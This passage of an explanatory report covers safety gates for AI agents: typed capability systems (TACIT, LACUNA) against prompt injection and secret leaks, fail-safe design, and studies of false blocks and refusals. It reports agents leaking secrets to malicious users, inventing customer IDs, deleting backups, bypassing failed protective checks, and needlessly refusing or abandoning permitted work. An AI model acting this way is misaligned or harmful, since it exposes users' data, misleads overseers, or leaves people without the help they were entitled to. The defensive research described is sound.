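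The wrapper also stops the indirect flows that FIDES permits. A program might compute whether the payroll exceeds a limit, but the answer stays inside a wrapper, so the program can't use it to decide whether to book a meeting.

Agents can still do useful work with secrets. TACIT lets the program send wrapped text to a separate, trusted model, such as one running on the company's own computer, and the reply comes back wrapped. If the program prints a wrapped summary, the user sees it on a private channel, while the agent sees only "Classified(****)".

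A program can also ask for temporary access to a folder, lasting for one block of code. If the block would return a value that could open files in the folder later, the compiler finds the folder's capability in the value's capture set and rejects the program.

The guarantee depends on the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the program, and the separate model that handles secrets, but not on the agent's model or anything that model reads. Scala normally lets programs bypass its checks, for example by overriding a value's type, but TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids this. People who write libraries for TACIT can still mark a module as safe without the compiler's approval, and are then responsible for checking it. Computer-checked proofs show that the underlying type system is sound, but it would take a further proof to show that safe mode provides every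 guarantee claimed for it.

### Leaks and finished tasks

To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions each, for 120 trials. In another 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be entitled to them. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text. The table gives the share of trials without a leak.

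| Model | Wrapped, all trials | Plain, planted instructions | Plain, malicious users | Plain, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% |

The overall figures for plain text look better than they should because 120 of the 131 trials used planted instructions, which rarely worked. When the user asked for secrets, MiniMax leaked them in 8 of 11 trials. On their own, 131 trials without a leak would show only that the true leak rate is probably below about 2.3%. The type system provides stronger evidence because the compiler's check doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried.

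Wrapping the secrets didn't stop the agents from finishing the 12 ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the trials with wrapping and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Sonnet's gain may come from the set-up, because without wrapping it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

Odersky and colleagues also measured whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. The researchers think clearly typed results and the compiler's error messages helped. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

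The compiler rejected few programs. On τ²-bench, 0.3% to 7.9% needed another attempt, and one or two retries were usually enough. Many of the errors were ordinary coding mistakes, such as writing a dollar sign incorrectly in Scala. Each check took less than a second.

TACIT also completed between 40% and 69% of tasks on AgentDojo, depending on the model and the area. CaMeL's published results were better in six of the eight comparisons, though TACIT was far ahead on travel with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 1,900 trials, the benchmark counted one attack as successful, because the agent quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's choice of hotel, even though it had booked the right one.

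### What TACIT leaves out

Odersky and colleagues name three limits. The most important is that a permitted program can still do the wrong thing. On τ²-bench, for example, a program can cancel the wrong reservation because all reservation numbers have the same type.

The guarantee also doesn't cover side channels, which are indirect signals such as how long a program takes to run. The third limit is that Scala's compiler can't check what other programs do when the agent's program starts them, so the protection is only as good as the list of commands the operator has approved. This matters a lot for coding agents, which do much of their work by running other programs. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping the list short and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

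### LACUNA: checking code as the agent writes it

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, lets a programmer leave a gap in a program, with a description of the task and the type of result needed. When the running program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if a programmer had written it there, so the code can use only the tools and data available at that point. The new code may contain further gaps, which the system fills in the same way.

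The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, an account holds 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence. The second step has the wrong type, so the compiler rejects both steps and the balance stays at 100. A language that checks types only while running would have subtracted the 50 before detecting the error, and a retry could have subtracted it again. The check can't prevent every half-finished action, because code that passes can still fail partway, such as when a network connection drops.

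LACUNA interfered with ordinary work more than TACIT did in its tests. Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's results on τ²-bench as on par with ordinary tool calls, but their stronger model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code this model wrote for the shop tasks, and 89% of the code a weaker model wrote for telephone-support tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen much less Scala than Python in training, so the gap may narrow as models improve. For now, TACIT's small gains on the same benchmark don't show that typed code works as well as tool calls for every design or model.

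LACUNA can also use capture sets to limit what the model's code may do. On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks still succeeded. Zhao and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how tightly the developer restricts permissions, because the compiler can't stop an agent from misusing a tool that its task allows.

### Which properties are cheap to prove?

The easiest properties to prove are limits on what an action can reach and where data can go. A compiler can check them from the program's text and the types of the tools, without a world model to predict the effects. The specification doesn't depend on the particular task, so people can reuse it. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines of code, and each new set of tools adds a few hundred more, roughly as much as the tool descriptions that agents already need. ActGov's rules depend more on the kind of task, which may be why they transferred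 so badly.

Proving that an action is the right one takes much more work, because someone first has to write down what "right" means. Odersky and colleagues chose types over full formal specifications partly because precise specifications are often unavailable. On the shared drive, a compiler could prove that a clean-up program changes nothing outside the temporary folder and sends nothing to anyone, but not that nobody needs the files in that folder, because that depends on people's plans, which aren't in the program or its types.

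## Is refusing always the safe choice?

Refusing an unproven action protects people only if the refusal itself causes no harm. Railway engineers designed their signals so that refusing is usually harmless, but with other machines it can cause harm.

### Signals that fail to red

On many railway lines, a small electric current runs along one rail, through a relay (a switch worked by a magnet) and back along the other rail. The signal can show green only while current reaches the relay. When a train enters the stretch, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery also turns the signal red by interrupting the current. eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, the US federal regulations on signalling, require this approach for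 nearly every control circuit that affects the safety of trains.

A railway track circuit is default-deny in hardware, because a driver gets a green light only while the current shows that the track is clear. It can still miss a train if rust or sand keeps the wheels from making good contact with the rails, and the signal behind that train may then stay green. Regulations require railways to take other precautions where they know of such conditions.

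Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a safe state when a part fails. This design implicitly assumes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it from its current one. For a train, the safe state is normally standing still. US regulations make sure trains can reach it by requiring signals to be far enough apart for a driver to stop without using the emergency brake.

Stopping can be unsafe even on a railway. A train that catches fire in a tunnel should usually keep moving until it is outside, where passengers can escape more easily. Bane NOR, which runs Norway's rail network, assumes that trains can drive out of a 20 km tunnel with a fire on board. The trains' fire barriers must hold for at least 15 minutes, long enough to travel that distance at 80 km/h.

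An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault. Commercial aircraft must stay safe after any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Designers achieve this partly with duplicate parts that don't depend on each other, such as several engines with separate controls and fuel supplies.

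### What were the Waymo cars waiting for?

Whether it is safe for a car to stop depends on where it stops and who else needs the road. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark lights, and that some stopped in the middle of intersections. One resident found five of them crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

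The cars' software was already programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes also sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told its California regulator that a car waits until somebody answers such a request. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller.

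In effect, each car had a gate that sent undetermined actions to a person and refused them until the person replied. Replies usually came quickly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

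Waiting times grow quickly once requests outnumber replies. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits, but if 15 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits half an hour for a reply. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggests that managing the queue poorly could make such delays longer. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so the order of replies may have mattered.

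In the earlier formula for asking a person, the loss from an interruption is a fixed amount, c, which is reasonable for one car at one intersection. But in the outage, hundreds of cars met the same unusual condition at once, and each stopped car could make the next one's stop more harmful. AI agents could have the same problem if thousands of copies get the same unfamiliar error and all wait for the same few people.

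Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He blamed Waymo's management, saying it couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Smith objects to the stopping itself. Under the industry's classification, a highly automated car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not count as reaching that condition.

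Waymo responded by giving the cars more information. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so the cars no longer need to send requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests.

These changes mainly address power cuts, and the next emergency may be different. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman calls on regulators to require some kind of proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Companies would then have to show that the fallback is safe as well as the driving. Smith points out that the cars can't get remote help if a disaster cuts wireless communications. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for tighter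 state rules for robotaxis during major events and emergencies after Waymo cars added to Fourth of July gridlock, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

### Half-finished work

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts with two calls, one to withdraw the money and one to deposit it. The gate allows the withdrawal but refuses the deposit because it can't verify the second account. The money is now in neither account. If the gate had refused the withdrawal, the money would have stayed in the first account.

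The same thing can happen when an agent moves customer records from an old database to a new one. If the gate blocks the next batch after half the records have moved, and the company's website reads only one of the databases, half the customers can't log in.

Database programmers deal with this with transactions, groups of steps that either all take effect or have no effect. A gate can do something similar by checking the whole group before the first step, as LACUNA's compiler does with each piece of code. But a transaction covers only what the database controls. Nobody can take back an email, and a bank may be unable to recall a payment it has sent elsewhere.

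A refusal can also do harm when the agent hasn't started anything. Suppose a hospital agent finds a dangerous test result and tries to alert a doctor whose address isn't on the allowlist. There is a 2% chance that the address is wrong and a stranger sees private data, which counts as a loss of 1,000. Without the alert, there is a 10% chance that nobody notices the result in time, which counts as a loss of 100,000.

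The threshold formula, p < B/(B + L), works here only if B includes the harm the alert would prevent. B is then 10,000, and the gate should allow the alert at any p below 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. If the operator counts only the nurse's time the alert would save, worth 5, the threshold falls to 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, and the gate blocks the alert. Waiting for more information has option value, but the patient may get worse in the meantime.

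### Harmful compared with what?

"Do nothing" is one of the agent's options, and it has effects like any other. To measure those effects, a gate needs a baseline to compare them with. Researchers who study side effects often use the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, or as it would be if the agent stopped now. The two are the same before the agent's first step. Once it has withdrawn the $500, they differ:

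| Next step | Compared with never having acted | Compared with stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $500 is missing | no change |
| Deposit the money as planned | $500 has moved between accounts | the second account gains $500 |
| Return the money | no change | the first account gains $500 |

If a gate's baseline is stopping now, stopping will always look harmless, because the gate is comparing stopping with stopping. An operator who chooses this baseline assumes, without checking, that refusing is safe.

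Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted reveals the missing money, but a gate that penalises every difference from this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo useful work. Suppose an agent has restarted a crashed server at the user's request. The server would still be down if the agent had never acted, so the agent could reduce its penalty by shutting the server down again.

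The choice of baseline matters less when a gate compares the options directly, because subtracting the same baseline from the expected losses of depositing, returning and stopping doesn't change which is smallest. The baseline does matter if the specification penalises every change or sets a fixed limit on the harm the agent may add.

LawZero's proposed gate compares acting with abstaining, but somebody has to decide what abstaining means. If a transfer is stopped after the withdrawal, abstaining could mean leaving the transfer half done or returning the money.

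### Acting while recovery is still possible

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system took over, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Refusing the pilot's commands would not have been enough to end the dive. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a safety system replaces dangerous commands with safe ones.

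A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A capable controller performs the task, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple controller may be much worse at the task, but engineers have proved that it can keep the system safe. A switch selects which of them is in control.

The simple controller can't rescue the system from every situation. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switch has to act while the system is still in one of these states:

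1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts where the command would lead.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the switch allows the command.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop (20² / (2 × 8)). The capable controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² for the tenth of a second until the switch's next decision. In that time the car would travel about 2 metres, and it would then need 25.8 metres to stop. The switch should therefore allow the command only if the wall is at least 28 metres away.

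Before each command, the switch only has to prove that the car will still be able to stop afterwards, not that the capable controller will drive safely for the rest of the journey. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a prediction over a short period is enough if it ends in a state that the system can safely maintain. For a car, that could be standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can circle while its fuel lasts, which gives people time to intervene.

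### Keeping a plan in reserve

Building a simple controller and proving that it is safe can be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking plans as the system runs. The backup controller takes the capable controller's next command and adds further commands that should bring the system to a permanently safe state. The switch simulates this plan using a world model.

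If the plan passes, the switch stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the switch carries out the next command in the last plan that passed. The system always has a safe plan in reserve, as long as it started with one, the world model is accurate and the switch works correctly. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, the neural-network controllers caused a collision when used without the switch. With the switch, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

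This is still default-deny, because the switch rejects any plan it can't verify. When it rejects a plan, it continues with one it has already checked. Mehmood and colleagues point out that rejecting every new plan would also satisfy their safety theorem.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the capable controller always stays in control. The capable controller's commands must always leave a way to recover, and the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists. The switch, which already has to reject every unsafe plan (soundness), must also accept every safe one (completeness).

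A gate for AI agents could apply the same test to each call. During the database migration, it could allow each batch only if the old database could still be restored from a tested copy afterwards. It wouldn't have to require proof that the whole migration will succeed. Restoring the copy could still lose orders that customers placed after the migration began, so the recovery plan would have to cover those too.

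*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a family of proposals for checking an AI system's outputs against a world model and a specification. Critics had objected that the resulting safety proofs would cover only short periods. The essay replies that proving recoverability over as few as two steps can be enough with a Simplex design, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far ahead such proofs can reach.

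### When no verified fallback exists

Some actions have effects that nothing can undo. Once the payroll sheet has reached a stranger, the agent can't make that person forget the figures. The gate then can't rely on the easier test of whether the effects are reversible, and must check whether sending the sheet is safe.

A fallback can also fail together with the system it is meant to protect. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex loses its guarantee if a fault in the operating system crashes the simple controller or the switch. PocketOS had backups, but its agent deleted them along with the database. An operator who relies on a backup should keep it where the agent can't delete it.

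Other fallbacks are hard to verify because their safety depends on how people react. If an agent has promised a supplier an answer by noon, staying silent may lose the contract, but no world model can reliably predict whether it will. According to the essay on guaranteed safe AI, its own approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do.

Operators can sometimes avoid the problem by having the gate refuse earlier. If nobody can reverse or finish a database migration that stops halfway, the gate should refuse the first batch, while the old database is still complete. That may not be possible when an agent joins a task already under way, such as responding to a cyberattack. The gate then has to compare the expected losses from every available option, including doing nothing. A service that must never stop needs a second, independent way to keep running. In the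 hospital, for example, the test results could also go directly to a doctor on call, who would see them even if the gate blocked the agent's alert.

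## What happens to a task when some of its actions are blocked?

The more actions a task takes, the more likely a gate is to block at least one harmless action. Suppose a task takes 200 safe actions, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked. About 55% of such tasks would have at least one false block (1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>). At 8.5% per action, the average task would have 17 false blocks, and only about one in 50 million would have none. Anthropic measured both rates for the classifier in Claude Code, 0.4% with its second stage and 8.5% without it.

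A false block does less damage if the agent can get past it, for example by using another tool. The table shows how many tasks would fail because of false blocks if the agent recovered from each one with a given probability.

| Chance of recovering from a false block | Tasks lost at 0.4% per action | Tasks lost at 8.5% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | practically all |
| 50% | 33% | practically all |
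| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 16% |

An agent with the worse gate would have to recover from about 99.5% of false blocks to lose as few tasks as an agent that recovers from 90% with the better gate.

In practice, false blocks are not independent, because a gate tends to repeat its mistakes. Of the 307 harmless examples that the guard in *StepGuard* (2026) wrongly flagged, 43.6% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. In *Agent MechSuits* (2026), another guardrail's largest groups of false alarms involved reading logs, listing files and deleting files within a limited area, which are most of what an agent does when tidying a shared drive.

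If the false blocks, still 0.4% of actions, all fell on 5% of tasks, the other 95% would have none, but each affected task would have 16 on average. Retrying would also help less, because the gate may block a certain command every time, whereas with independent errors a second attempt succeeds 99.6% of the time.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the share of safe tasks an agent finished was closely related to how often its guardrail raised false alarms. One guardrail raised false alarms 2.7% of the time when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.4% of the time when it checked the agent's plan, perhaps because the verbs in a plan look riskier out of context. With the perception check, the agent finished 59.2% of safe tasks, compared with 61.9% without a guardrail.

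### Safe success rate

The safe success rate is the share of tasks that an agent finishes correctly without violating the specification. A task doesn't count if the agent breaks a rule on the way to the right result, or if it obeys every rule but doesn't finish.

The safe success rate depends on what the agent does after an action is blocked, not only on the share of bad actions the gate blocks. Suppose an agent attempts one forbidden action in each of 100 tasks, and the gate blocks all 100 actions. The safe success rate is 0% if the agent then gives up every time, and 100% if it always finds a permitted way to finish.

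A single violation makes the whole task unsafe, so repeated attempts raise the risk. If an agent attempts ten violations in one task and the gate has an independent 94% chance of blocking each one, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through.

### A gate that caught 94% of violations

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, running each task three times. An agent violated the rules if it changed a customer's records before verifying the customer's identity, made an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, or invented details such as a user ID.

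The researchers compared three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the second, Triad, the same model played three roles. A planner chose the next step, an actor proposed a tool call, and a verifier approved or rejected it. The third, Triad-Safety, also gave the verifier explicit rules from the company's policy. After a rejection, the actor saw the verifier's reason and could try again. Each cell below gives the share of tasks finished correctly, followed by the safe success rate.

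| Model and tasks | Direct tool calls | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the violations that agents proposed, but safe success exceeded 5% in only one setting. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so these low rates don't show that blocking made tasks fail. The share of tasks finished hardly changed with the verifier, and on GLM-4-9B's airline tasks, safe success rose from 0.7% to about 5%.

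Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved invented identifiers. In one case without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent finished the task. Triad-Safety might not have stopped the search, because the verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer's record. Sah and colleagues recommend a programmed check that each identifier came from an earlier step in the session.

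They also report a low recovery rate, which is the share of tasks that agents finished after at least one block. It ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to almost zero on complex retail tasks. But these models often failed even when nothing was blocked. Across all the Triad and Triad-Safety runs, agents finished 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier rejected something, 21.3% of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error, and only 7.7% of tasks with both.

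The "tax" in the title is the extra computing. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as direct tool calls. Refusals account for only part of the increase, because the planner and verifier run on every turn, even when nothing is wrong.

The study provides little evidence about how larger models would cope. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that nobody has replicated the study's exact figures. The review rates the certainty of the finding as "Very Low", the lowest rating on its scale.

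### How agents get stuck

After a refusal, the agent still has the same request and tools, so the blocked action may still look best to it. In 28 of Sah and colleagues' runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, giving the same reason each time. The system then let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue, which a strict default-deny gate would not do. Only one of the 28 runs succeeded. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 30 turns to 80 brought no improvement.

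Other agents give up too early. Reviewers of a coding agent with the guardrails from *AgentGuard* (2026) found 55 runs in which the agent left some harmless work undone that it could have finished. They also found 129 runs in which the guardrails made the agent's behaviour safer, and in 100 of these it still finished all the harmless work.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that training may explain why agents handle refusals badly. A model learns from examples of what to do next, and perhaps few of those examples contain a refusal. A block would then put the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make a mistake, and each mistake can lead to another unfamiliar situation. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long could contain a hundred times as many mistakes. They present this as a hypothesis, and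 none of the 38 studies they reviewed tested it.

### Planning before the first action

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent prepare a plan that can also guide it after a refusal. Soteria works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the company's policy into formal rules, which people check and correct. This took a few hours per benchmark.
2. For each request, the agent writes a plan with branches for what it might find. An automated verifier checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.
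3. If the plan fails, the verifier explains why and the agent tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.
4. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent then sees the reason and the remaining steps of the plan.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The agent plans to look up the booking, check that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The policy also forbids cancelling if the customer has already taken one of the flights. The plan doesn't check for this, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tool. If the agent skips this check while following a corrected plan, the monitor blocks the cancellation and the plan shows the missing step. The agent may depart from the plan as long as it doesn't break any rules.

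He and colleagues tested Soteria on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks such as managing files and editing documents. The table compares Soteria's safe success rate with the best result from four alternatives: an agent with no gate and three existing guardrail systems.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best alternative | Toolathlon, Soteria |
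|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On average, Soteria's safe success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Its agents broke none of the formal rules, which is unsurprising because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected some rules while auditing the results, so an operator writing rules for new tasks should expect more mistakes.

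To see which parts mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash, safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 50% | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 62% |

The largest gain came from the monitor, which blocks actions. When it was added, the share of tasks finished, whether safely or not, rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini. Blocking therefore doesn't have to lower task success when the agent has a plan to return to.

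The comparison doesn't show how much the plan helped agents recover, because no version had the monitor without a plan. The closest to such a version is AgentSpec, one of the three guardrail systems, which also checks calls against formal rules but has no verified plan. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, safe success averaged 50.8% for Soteria, 48.0% for AgentSpec and 35.2% for an agent with no gate. The difference between Soteria and AgentSpec could be due to chance, and Soteria had only three planning retries in this test instead of eight.

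Part of Soteria's advantage comes from its plan, which specifies the next action, rather than from refusals. Without a gate, Claude Opus 4.6 often found the right customer, order and product in the retail tasks but then handed the case to a human instead of making the exchange.

Soteria still stopped agents from finishing some tasks. On Toolathlon, Opus finished 30.2% of tasks without a gate, though many of these involved violations, and 18.6% with Soteria. Haiku's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Planning also made customer-service tasks more expensive, since the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini rose from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and for all four models they cost less with Soteria than without a gate.

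### Does it help to explain a refusal?

Sah and colleagues' verifier gave reasons and Soteria suggests how to proceed, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much such feedback matters. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations more directly with a default-deny gate called LeanGuard. It compared five models on τ²-bench with no gate, with a refusal stating only that the call didn't run, and with a refusal naming the broken rule and adding a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

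| | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions the agent later carried out properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

Agents finished significantly fewer tasks when a gate blocked actions without explanation than when there was no gate. Adding explanations recovered about half the loss, although the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance. Explanations more clearly reduced repeated calls. One small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions when refusals came without explanations, compared with 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when refusals were explained.

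Many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead, such as changing another customer's order, so the low recovery rate, even with explanations, is not necessarily a poor result. A more useful measure is whether an agent finds a permitted way to finish when there is one.

A gate can make it easier to find an allowed action by proposing one. Sankar and colleagues replayed the refusals afterwards and found that 252 of the 1,613 policy denials were due to a wrong value in the call. For 88 of these, a search program found a similar call and proved that the rules allowed it, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections changed the call to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on task success is unknown.

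Agent-C, a system covered in Dantas and colleagues' review, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one as the model writes it. With GPT-5, this raised task completion from 66.1% to 70.6% and compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%.

Explaining a problem to an agent does not always change its plan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what agents do when a protective step fails, for example when an agent must scan a report for sensitive data before uploading it and the scanner is down. In 68 runs, agents kept planning the unprotected step after receiving genuine notice that the check had failed. The researchers' gate prevented every such violation in 576 runs. During service failures, helping one model find a protected route, such as another scanner, raised safe completion by 22.2 percentage points over blocking alone, but the benefit varied between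 models.

Whether an agent can finish a task also depends on the kind of problem it meets. In a small test in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, an agent recovered within two turns in all 14 runs that the gate had put on hold for missing evidence. When the task was ambiguous, the agent finished only 13 of 24 runs, and people had to take over the other 11. An agent can often fetch missing evidence, but it can't determine what the user meant if the user hasn't said.

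### Refusals that help and refusals that can't

Blocking a bad action can increase task success, because the action might have ruined the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks to the τ²-bench airline tools, which otherwise carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

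These checks allow calls by default, even if a check crashes. Their accuracy varied greatly. In an audit, the check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while the check on baggage was wrong 40 out of 42 times. Reddy and colleagues gave a reason with every refusal, so part of the gain may come from the explanations.

Explanations can't help when the agent has no way to get permission. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and let the agents read data but not change anything. Every refusal came with an explanation, yet the share of harmless tasks the agents finished fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the share stayed at about 75%. *SkillGuard* (2026) reports a much smaller loss from a gate that enforces a list of permissions for each of an agent's skills. Task success fell by 6.5%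 overall and didn't fall for two of the agent systems tested.

Agents finished fewer harmless tasks on DTap because default-deny was combined with permissions too narrow for the work. A permissive gate with no rule against the changes those tasks needed would have let the agents finish more of them, but it would also have let through many of the attacks that LeanGuard stopped. When the attacker instructed the agent directly, attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without a gate and 5.9% with LeanGuard. For tasks that need changes, the operator has to grant suitable permissions or give the agent a way to request them. Better explanations of blocked actions can help an agent finish a task under default-deny only if it already has a permitted way to do so.

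## Why do people switch off gates that refuse or ask too often?

A gate prevents harm only while it is on and, if it asks a person for approval, only while that person reads the requests. Users can turn off most gates on ordinary computers, and they have a reason to after losing an afternoon to false blocks or clicking "approve" two hundred times in a day.

### Why ignoring alarms can make sense

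Suppose a gate asks the user before every command. Reading a command properly takes 20 seconds, which is worth about 33 cents at $60 an hour. If one command in 5,000 would do $1,000 of damage, a user who catches every bad command prevents an average of 20 cents of damage per prompt, so they would be better off approving everything. If the rate were one in 500, the same user would prevent $2 of damage per prompt, and reading would be well worth the time. Users have even less reason to read when they are the ones facing a deadline and their employer would bear the damage.

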